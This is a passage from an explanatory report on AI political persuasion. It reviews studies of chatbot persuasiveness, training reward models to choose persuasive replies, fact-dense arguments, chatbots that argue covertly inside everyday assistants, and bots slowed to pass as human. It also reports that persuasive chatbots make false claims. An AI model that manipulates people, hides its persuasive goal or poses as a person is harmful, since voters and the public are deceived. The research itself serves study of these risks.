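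This order is based on how much access a manipulator needs at the start, which is a poor guide to how much influence they end up with. The employee with the council's chatbot could mislead every resident who consulted it, and residents would trust it more than a stranger's account. A better model doesn't guarantee a bigger audience either. Researchers often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic rated LKM, which was using Claude, at 2, while Recorded Future reports that CopyCop routinely reaches 3 or 4 with a small, error-prone model.

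Different organisations made those two ratings, and CopyCop's rewritten news contributed little to its success. The stories that spread mostly relied on deepfakes and invented whistleblowers, and friendly influencers passed them on to their followers. The AI-written articles supplied enough ordinary news to make the websites look real, and a small open-weight model was good enough to write them.

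### What closing the weights would still do

An operator with an open-weight model can train it specifically to persuade people, and no provider will see the training or the conversations that follow. This is a better argument for restricting weights than the hope of shutting manipulators out. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report from January 2023, listed as an open question whether propagandists would do better with models engineered for influence than with general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues have since trained a small open-weight Llama model to persuade about as well as a much larger hosted one.

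Dougan's plan to train a model on Russian news agency articles was cruder, because it would give the model a pro-Russian slant without necessarily making it more convincing. But a better-informed operator with enough data on which replies change people's minds could do what Hackenburg's team did. The resulting chatbot might hold thousands of private conversations with voters, and no provider would have an account to ban or status reports on its servers.

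Closing the weights would force that operator to choose between a hosted model, whose provider might notice the operation, and human persuaders, who cost more. It would therefore make the operator easier to detect, even if the provider rarely refused a request. The Takaichi case supports this argument for restriction better than the original one, because ChatGPT's records were much more useful against the operation than its refusal.

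No single company or country can keep every developer's model weights closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already face cheaper competition from Chinese developers whose models customers can run and modify themselves. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also stressed security and control. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance openness against those concerns. Developers also can't recall open-weight models they have already released.

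Restrictions could therefore keep only future models out of manipulators' hands. That would make little difference to someone who wants comments, translations or filler for a fake news site, because open-weight models can already produce them. It would matter more to someone who wants to change people's minds in conversation, if future models are much better at this than the ones already available.

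## How a conversation with an AI changes opinions

A manipulator who wants a more convincing chatbot can use a bigger model, give it better instructions, train it to persuade, or supply it with facts about the listener. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) measured how much each of these adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 statements about political issues. One statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated a statement on three 0–100 scales and wrote why they felt that way. Most then talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them without revealing that goal. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless,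 such as cats or working from home. Everyone then rated the statement again.

In the study, a persuasive conversation with an AI moved opinion by an average of about 9 points more than a chat about cats did. The study involved 42,357 people, and its total of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every experiment they joined.

### Conversation, size and instructions

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by the model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report the added effect of conversation as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is closer to 48% of 6.1.

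Other researchers have found no advantage in conversation. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and her colleagues used AI to try to persuade nearly 3,700 Americans on immigration and schools (Petrova, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, 2026). Some people read one generic paragraph, and others debated the AI for six turns. The debate worked no better than the paragraph, and opinions shifted by an average of about 2.5 to 4 points across the experiments.

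These results may be compatible. Argyle's team checked that every version contained the same core claims, so their conversations gave people no extra reasons to change their minds. In the British experiments, conversations averaged seven turns, so the model could present many more facts than would fit in a 200-word message. Argyle's groups also averaged fewer than 400 people, so her team could have missed a modest advantage for conversation.

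Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Hackenburg's team found that a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, their measure of size, added 1.59 points to the shift in people's opinions (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The smallest model, with half a billion weights, moved people by only about a point, while a model with 405 billion weights and the same conversational training moved them by nearly 9. The team found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own ways.

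Post-training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both were the same size. Based on the trend across models, a developer would need more than a hundred times as much computing power to get that gain from size alone. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions. The newest models they tested date from spring 2025, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

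The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. In some conversations, the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they gave it one of seven strategies, including storytelling, pointing out how many other people agree, and moral reframing, which means tying a position to the listener's own values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a 27% gain. Later experiments have produced mixed results for this instruction.

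Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out someone's views before offering arguments, both did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. The result for deep canvassing is surprising because human canvassers have changed people's minds with it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI less empathetic than a human, so their result doesn't show that deep canvassing works poorly for humans.

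### Training a model to choose its words

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, they trained a model further to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance.

The other method used a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It worked in three steps:

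1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations and recorded how much each participant's opinion had changed.
2. They showed the reward model unfinished versions of these conversations, and trained it to predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.
3. In new conversations, the reward model picked the best of the chatbot's dozen or more drafts at each turn.

Suppose a resident tells the Yes campaign's chatbot that she drives her disabled mother to the chemist on the high street. The chatbot drafts several replies. One offers sympathy, another says that disabled drivers will still be able to park outside, and another changes the subject to air pollution. The reward model picks the reply most similar to those that came before a change of mind in earlier conversations. Nothing in this procedure would stop the chatbot from promising disabled parking that the council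 has no plans to provide.

Using a reward model to choose among draft replies added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 on open-weight models. The gain on commercial models was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose from. All the drafts for a reply also followed the same strategy, so the reward model could not, for example, switch from a story to a statistic. A version that could choose between strategies might do better.

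With a reward model choosing its messages, a small Llama model was as persuasive as a much larger hosted one, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A manipulator who copied this method would need data on which messages change opinions. Hackenburg's team had surveyed people before and after tens of thousands of conversations, and an ordinary troll farm has no comparable data. It could train a reward model on likes or replies instead, but that model would choose messages that get attention, which may not be the ones that change minds.

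### Why facts persuade

To find out what the more persuasive conversations had in common, Hackenburg's team measured their "information density", the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in each one. This includes claims like "the council recorded 40 accidents on the high street last year" but not opinions like "streets should be for people". The team used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its totals closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

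Across the strategies the researchers compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the combinations of model, training and instructions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe why some versions of the AI persuaded more than others, not how much of any one person's change of mind was due to facts.

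The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. On open-weight models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, but the reward model added 2.32 points. It probably also selected more relevant facts or better moments to use them. The researchers also randomly assigned instructions rather than individual facts, and an instruction to use evidence may change a chatbot's tone as well as its content.

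*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of facts more directly. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that supported rival candidates, and told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence.

In a Canadian experiment, one group talked with a chatbot that favoured the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and another with one that favoured the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. Afterwards, the groups' average preferences were 10 points apart on a 0–100 scale. When the chatbots had to avoid facts, the gap was only about 4 points. In Poland, the same restriction reduced the gap from 10 points to about 2. The chatbots that avoided facts also did less to answer objections in advance and to make people think, so facts may not explain the whole difference.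 Still, these results are much stronger evidence that facts help chatbots persuade people than a count of the claims chatbots make.

### The American election

Lin's team began with the 2024 US presidential election. They asked 2,306 Americans which policy or personal quality mattered most to them in a candidate. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), but it influenced them anyway.

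The gap between the two groups was 2.9 points, much smaller than in Canada or Poland. Each gap is the difference in opinion between people whom two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 9-point average in Britain. If the two Canadian chatbots were equally effective, for instance, each moved opinion by about 5 points.

The chatbots had more effect on people who supported the other candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more across the experiments.

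Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. Another of Lin's experiments fits this explanation. The team asked 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which fewer people have firm opinions about. Among those without extreme views, chatbots arguing for and against the measure produced a gap of almost 23 points. This comparison included only 193 people, but even the lower end of the confidence interval was 17 points. A manipulator could therefore probably shift opinions more with a conversation about an obscure referendum than with one about a famous candidate.

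The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting, for instance by arguing that a single vote wouldn't affect the result. The encouragement raised people's stated likelihood of voting by around 2.5 points, but the attempts to discourage voting had no detectable effect. At least half of the participants had started out by putting their chance of voting at 100%, so there was room for it to fall. Kramer's fake Biden call was also meant to discourage voting, but unlike Lin's chatbots, it misled people about who was speaking.

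### False claims

Many of the AI's factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg's team had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of human fact-checkers. The rating model scored 19% of the claims at 50 or below. Accuracy usually fell when the researchers made the AI more persuasive.

When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56%. Adding a reward model reduced the accuracy of open-weight models by about 2 percentage points. The share of false claims was almost 13 points higher for the newer GPT-4o than for the older, less persuasive version. Only imitation training improved accuracy, by about 5 points, but it hardly affected persuasion.

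The evidence suggests that the AI's false claims were a by-product and not what persuaded people. A model that has to produce 25 facts about parking, for example, may run out of true ones. For a given number of claims, versions of the AI that made more false ones were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became slightly less persuasive, though the difference could have been due to chance. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both Hackenburg's and Lin's studies, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

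The experiment with deliberate fabrication provides limited evidence about the effect of lying, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A well-chosen lie could still be more persuasive than anything this model invented. Even if lies have no special advantage, a manipulator has little reason to check the chatbot's claims, since false ones don't seem to make it less persuasive.

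Lin's team also found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The accuracy gap was 22.5 points on a 0–100 scale in the United States. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the right-wing chatbots as substantially less accurate across countries, but in the standard conversations the gap was only about 6 points in Poland and 2 in Canada. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may contain fewer accurate facts that are useful to the right.

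The American gap in accuracy doesn't seem to come from one unusual model. When Lin's team gave 12 other models the same opening messages from participants, the pro-Trump replies were again less accurate. The gap also doesn't seem to come from political bias in the AI that checked the replies. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans rated 80 of its assessments, and on average they agreed with each one.

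But the checker's scores reflected more than factual accuracy. It gave a paragraph praising Trump's integrity 0 out of 100, partly because it considered the paragraph highly biased, and gave the same score to one praising Harris's transparency. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether praise for a candidate's competence was a factual claim. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the checker scored opinions, especially in conversations about the candidates' character.

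### Everything at once

A manipulator would combine whatever methods worked. To estimate how persuasive that could be, Hackenburg's team used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, training, instructions and personal information would have the greatest effect. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the shift was 26.1 points.

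In these conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 factual claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation from the study.

Even a shift of 26 points may leave an opponent on the same side. Someone who went from 10 to 36 would still oppose the proposal, though perhaps be less likely to campaign against it.

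### Personalisation

Personalisation means fitting a message to facts about its recipient. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that claimed it could infer people's personalities from their online data and send each person the advertisements most likely to influence them. The company took data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). Language models could make such targeting much cheaper because they can write a different message for every voter.

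Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's initial rating of the statement and written reasons for it. In later experiments, they also used facts such as age, education and political party to train the chatbots or the reward model. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect that was 8.5 points without it, and no version added more than a point. The study had enough participants for the researchers to be fairly sure that this small gain was real.

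Other experiments also found no clear benefit from personalisation. Argyle's personalised messages were no more persuasive than her generic one. In the Reddit experiment, personalised replies earned barely more deltas than generic ones. When Lin's team removed personalisation from some of the Polish conversations, the persuasive effect fell by 1.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from a drop of 6 points to a rise of 3, so this is weak evidence either way.

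In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal facts about the participant, such as their age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing with it more were 81% higher than after a debate with a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than the human opponents.

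The 81% increase can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's 0.43 points, because the first concerns how many people moved towards their opponent's view and the second measures how far people moved. If people had an even chance of moving towards a human opponent's view, odds 81% higher would mean a 64% chance of moving towards GPT-4's. More importantly, the 81% compares a personalised AI with a person. It includes any advantage that GPT-4 had without personal information, so it isn't an estimate of what personalisation adds.

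Salvi's result is also much less precise, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 161%. GPT-4 clearly beat people when it had personal information and didn't clearly beat them without it, but this doesn't prove that the information made the difference, because the true effects in the two cases could be fairly similar. The studies also differed in format, with a short, structured debate in Salvi's and a conversation of up to ten turns in Hackenburg's.

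Even a generic chatbot learns a lot about a person during an open conversation. Once the resident has mentioned her mother's trips to the chemist, the chatbot can respond to that worry without any purchased data about her. This may be why facts collected in advance add so little. Hackenburg's large, direct comparison is the better guide to political persuasion in conversation, and the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by using private information about them looks exaggerated.

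Personal data may still help a manipulator in other ways. Kramer needed a list of likely Democratic voters to decide whom to call, even though they all heard the same recording. A fraudster could also gain more from knowing the name of a widow's late husband than a campaigner would from knowing a voter's age, though none of these experiments tested that.

### A month later

Hackenburg's team recontacted some participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained. In one set of conversations, the average effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2.

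The written message's effect lasted better than the conversation's. It fell from 6.1 points to 3.0 after a month, by which time the conversation's advantage had almost disappeared. The one-month figures for both are uncertain by a point or more, and they come from one model and only ten political issues. But if the pattern holds, a campaigner who reaches voters a month before an election might do nearly as well with a good leaflet as with a conversation, and conversation would be more useful just before people vote.

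In the American election experiment, the lasting effect was less certain. Lin and colleagues measured how far each person moved during the conversation and found that about a third of that movement remained more than a month later. However, this measure doesn't compare the two randomly assigned groups. When the researchers compared them, about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained, which was less than one point. With fewer people in the follow-up, they couldn't distinguish this gap from no effect.

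These studies may underestimate how long the effects of real manipulation would last. Hackenburg's participants learned right after the experiment that the AI had been trying to persuade them, and the researchers encouraged them to reflect on any change in their views. A manipulator's targets would not be told. On the other hand, a voter would usually also hear from the other side over the following month, perhaps through its own chatbots.

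### Paid participants and real targets

Hackenburg's participants had volunteered for a study and passed a short writing test, which screened out people who didn't make the effort to write a few coherent sentences. One of Lin's referees raised a similar concern, that people willing to spend several minutes talking with an AI may be unusually open to its arguments. Weighting Hackenburg's results to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference, but it can't correct for differences in willingness to talk with an AI.

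The results also rely on self-reported opinions. After nine minutes with a polite, well-informed chatbot, someone might move a slider a few points out of courtesy, or because they have guessed what the researchers are looking for. But some effects remained a month later, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Another referee pointed out that a staunch supporter whose support falls from 100 to 98 has barely changed their mind. In Lin's experiments, though, some people did change their stated vote. Canadians who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked with the opposing chatbot, though people may not vote as they say they will.

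Two newer studies partly answer these objections. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14,779 British adults. The conversations led more people to take political action, which the team measured by signatures and donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests AI against champion debaters.

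Some of these studies share researchers, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Hackenburg led both the *Science* study and the petition study, and Rand and Hause Lin worked on both the *Science* study and the election experiments. Two separate teams also found that AI can change opinions, so that finding doesn't depend on one group of researchers. Argyle's team found smaller effects and no benefit from conversation, while Chen and colleagues found a lasting effect. The size of the effect, and how much of it comes from conversation, is less certain.

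The biggest difference between these experiments and a real campaign is probably how much attention people give the AI. The AI was most persuasive when it could present a lot of information, which takes time. The researchers doubt how many people would put up with long, demanding political conversations outside a study, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement had a conversation, even though they were offered a dollar.

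## AI compared with human persuaders and campaign advertising

In typed conversations with strangers, leading AI models now change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. Researchers first established this in 2026. Most earlier comparisons found AI and humans about equally persuasive, though many gave one side an unfair advantage.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose the campaign to close the high street wants to know whether its chatbot is more persuasive than its volunteers. A fair test would reward the volunteers for changing people's minds, because otherwise they may not try hard. It would also give them time to read about traffic and parking, because the chatbot has already learned from a vast amount of text. The chatbot and the volunteers should use the same medium and talk to the same kind of people. If the chatbot talks only to residents who clicked on an advertisement,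 while the volunteers talk to whoever opens the door, the chatbot has the easier audience.

Time and length are harder to equalise, because a chatbot can write 300 words before a volunteer has typed a sentence. A campaign can find out which of them argues better by having both write equally long messages at the same speed. But the other may win more supporters in the same number of conversations when each writes as much as it can.

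The choice of human opponent also affects how well a comparison reflects real manipulation. Testing AI against champion debaters shows how it compares with the best people, but few manipulators can hire champions. The staff of a troll farm, writing in a second language, are probably closer in skill to the ordinary people whom studies recruit online.

### The early draws

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used data from late 2023 to compare GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. Both wrote messages of under 200 words for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. Overall, GPT-4's messages shifted opinion by 2 to 3 points more than the consultants' did on a 0–100 scale.

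However, GPT-4 had a clear lead only when it argued for right-wing positions, and it was about equal to the consultants on left-wing ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, who may have written poor arguments for views they opposed. Consultants may also work in teams and spend weeks on a campaign's material, so a short written argument was not a good test of their best work.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans, covering 17,422 people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and the average combined single messages by GPT-3 with whole conversations by much newer models. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive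 any particular chatbot is, although it fairly summarizes research up to May 2025.

One of the seven studies had already found an advantage for AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window tried to influence their answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, and was randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

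People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large. When the argument was for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude.

Liu's team later tested DeepSeek v3, which had no clear overall advantage over humans but was better at persuading people of wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

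Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers became much less likely to follow its later advice, but those who had caught out a human persuader did not. A manipulator who uses a chatbot to deceive the same person repeatedly may face the same problem.

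Claude outperformed human persuaders who barely made an argument. They wrote an average of only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. They may not have tried very hard despite being paid, or they may not have been able to type fast enough.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg's team looked for stronger human persuaders to compare with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The team registered its plans for all four experiments in advance.

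The first three experiments measured changes in opinion on British policies much as the team's earlier study did, but the persuader was either a human or an AI, and nobody told participants which. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They also chose the ten statements, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively.

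| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
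| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were all instructed to persuade by providing information. They shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

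The human persuaders had financial incentives to do well. The best four in every group except the ordinary people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew as their results approached the AI's.

No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. However, each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the researchers used a method that pulls individual estimates towards the group average. This would make an exceptional persuader hard to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

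The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. After using the tool, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

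### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly as the debaters and delayed its replies by a similar time, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

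So the AI won by saying far more in each conversation, not by choosing short replies better than a champion could. Participants' ratings support this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier evidence on information density. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer claims. Judging by the reported increase, they made fewer than five per conversation. Each claim must have been more persuasive, or the debaters must have persuaded people in other ways.

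The experiment also did not separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the researchers changed both at once. The restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns per conversation and the coached debaters 4.7, so the two sides were still not quite equal. The rules prevented debaters from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers could respond faster than they did.

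A manipulator has no reason to slow a chatbot down unless the chatbot is posing as a person. Participants rated the AI as more human-like when it was restricted to short, slow messages, so a bot posing as a neighbour might need the same limits. It would then be about as persuasive as champion debaters instead of more persuasive, but one operator could run thousands of copies.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. How much they thought the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so an operator could choose an inaccurate model without the audience noticing.

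### Asking for money

In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised the share of people who signed by as much as 19.7 percentage points. The study suggested that getting people to act is a different skill from changing their opinions, so the fourth experiment with human experts tested action separately from opinion change, with different instructions for the AI.

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what individual donations achieve. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

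Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6p per person and Claude by 21.3p. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, though this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimate of the 14.7p difference is more precise. More people donated after talking with Claude, and donors gave more on average.

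The canvassers were working for the cause they knew best, but they were writing rather than speaking. People may also give away a £1 bonus more easily than their own money. When participants received another £1 a few months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

The changes in political opinion also mostly faded. Among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

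### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach far more people through advertisements than through conversations, so chatbots should also be compared with video. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute film in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper, in-state college fees. Both moved opinion by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. A newer Claude model was also no more persuasive than 30–60 second advertisements on three issues.

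A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found a different result in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. On the same immigration question, a short advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points. The four chatbots in that experiment raised it by an average of 20.3 points, and each raised it more than the advertisement did.

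The researchers also planned to show an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, viewers saw a blank page. They instead used a figure from the 2025 study, where that advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 percentage points, and reduced it to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots shifted opinion by an average of 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points more than the adjusted figure and 3.9 points more than the original.

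The second experiment tested newer models and had no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 followed at around 15, and Grok 4 came last at 11.8. Claude had also come first in the earlier experiment.

A manipulator could have used any of these models. Every model in the first experiment argued for its assigned position, and only one conversation in the second experiment contained a refusal, when Claude discussed both sides instead. Refusals would have been odd, since campaigners make policy arguments like these every day.

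Instructions to use information made some models more persuasive and others less. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without those instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to take action, such as calling their representative, and conversations with more urging tended to shift opinion more. That doesn't prove the urging worked, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once someone is starting to agree.

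Conversations that relied more on named sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others. A chatbot can make many factual claims without citing anyone, so this finding may not contradict the evidence that such claims persuade people. A manipulator would probably have to test instructions on the model they planned to use.

### A conversation is not a short video

The comparison with advertisements controls for very little. In the first of the 2026 experiments, a typical chat lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, whereas a speaker says perhaps 150 words in a minute. The chatbot could also answer objections, unlike the person in the video. The experiment therefore shows that a long conversation persuades people more than a short advertisement, but it does not show whether a human would have done just as well in the same conversation.

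Differences in conversation length also make it hard to tell how much the models improved between the two studies. The chatbots in the 2025 study wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about half as many as those in the 2026 study, and followed different instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the new advantage to more capable models, but some of it may come from longer chats.

Even if the comparison is unequal, a campaign only wants to know which method wins more votes for the money. The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertising. But they assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its effect measured in surveys when used in real life, the lowest of their 12 experts' estimates, and that a chatbot keeps all of it. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about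 $7 per persuaded voter.

### Voices, friends and unwilling listeners

The expert contests all took place in text, where AI's speed gives it the greatest advantage. Speech limits that advantage, because a listener needs about two minutes to hear the 294 words of a typical AI reply, whoever is talking. The best direct comparison of AI and human speech is an old one, from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI tested a voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 Americans and found that its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans, while its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings.

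Researchers have since studied newer AI voices without comparing them with people. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents that sounded either male or female, and the two were equally persuasive overall. Face-to-face conversation might help humans more, because people can respond to each other's expressions and build rapport. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, so being seen may not help much.

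The human experts were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that a debater has to earn in 14 minutes. The AI did not compete with experienced salespeople, politicians or fraudsters either, some of whom spend months winning a person's confidence.

A chatbot might build trust over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue subtly against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

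Eight weeks with the familiar chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The familiar chatbot had few opportunities to persuade anyone, since 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how seldom a political subject comes up than of how far people trust a chatbot they know, and it did not compare the chatbot with a human friend.

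The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on unwilling audiences. The expert contests, like the earlier experiments, relied on paid volunteers, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion ignores whether people consider it legitimate for an AI to approach them. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through advertisements on Meta. Canvassers approach people who didn't ask to talk, and none of these experiments tested whether AI can do the same.

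## Fake people, fake institutions and manufactured agreement

The persuaders in the expert contests had to change minds with what they wrote. An influence operation can put less work into the argument and lie about who is making it or how many people agree with it. In the high street example, the comments from the thousand invented residents don't have to be especially convincing, as long as readers believe the residents are real.

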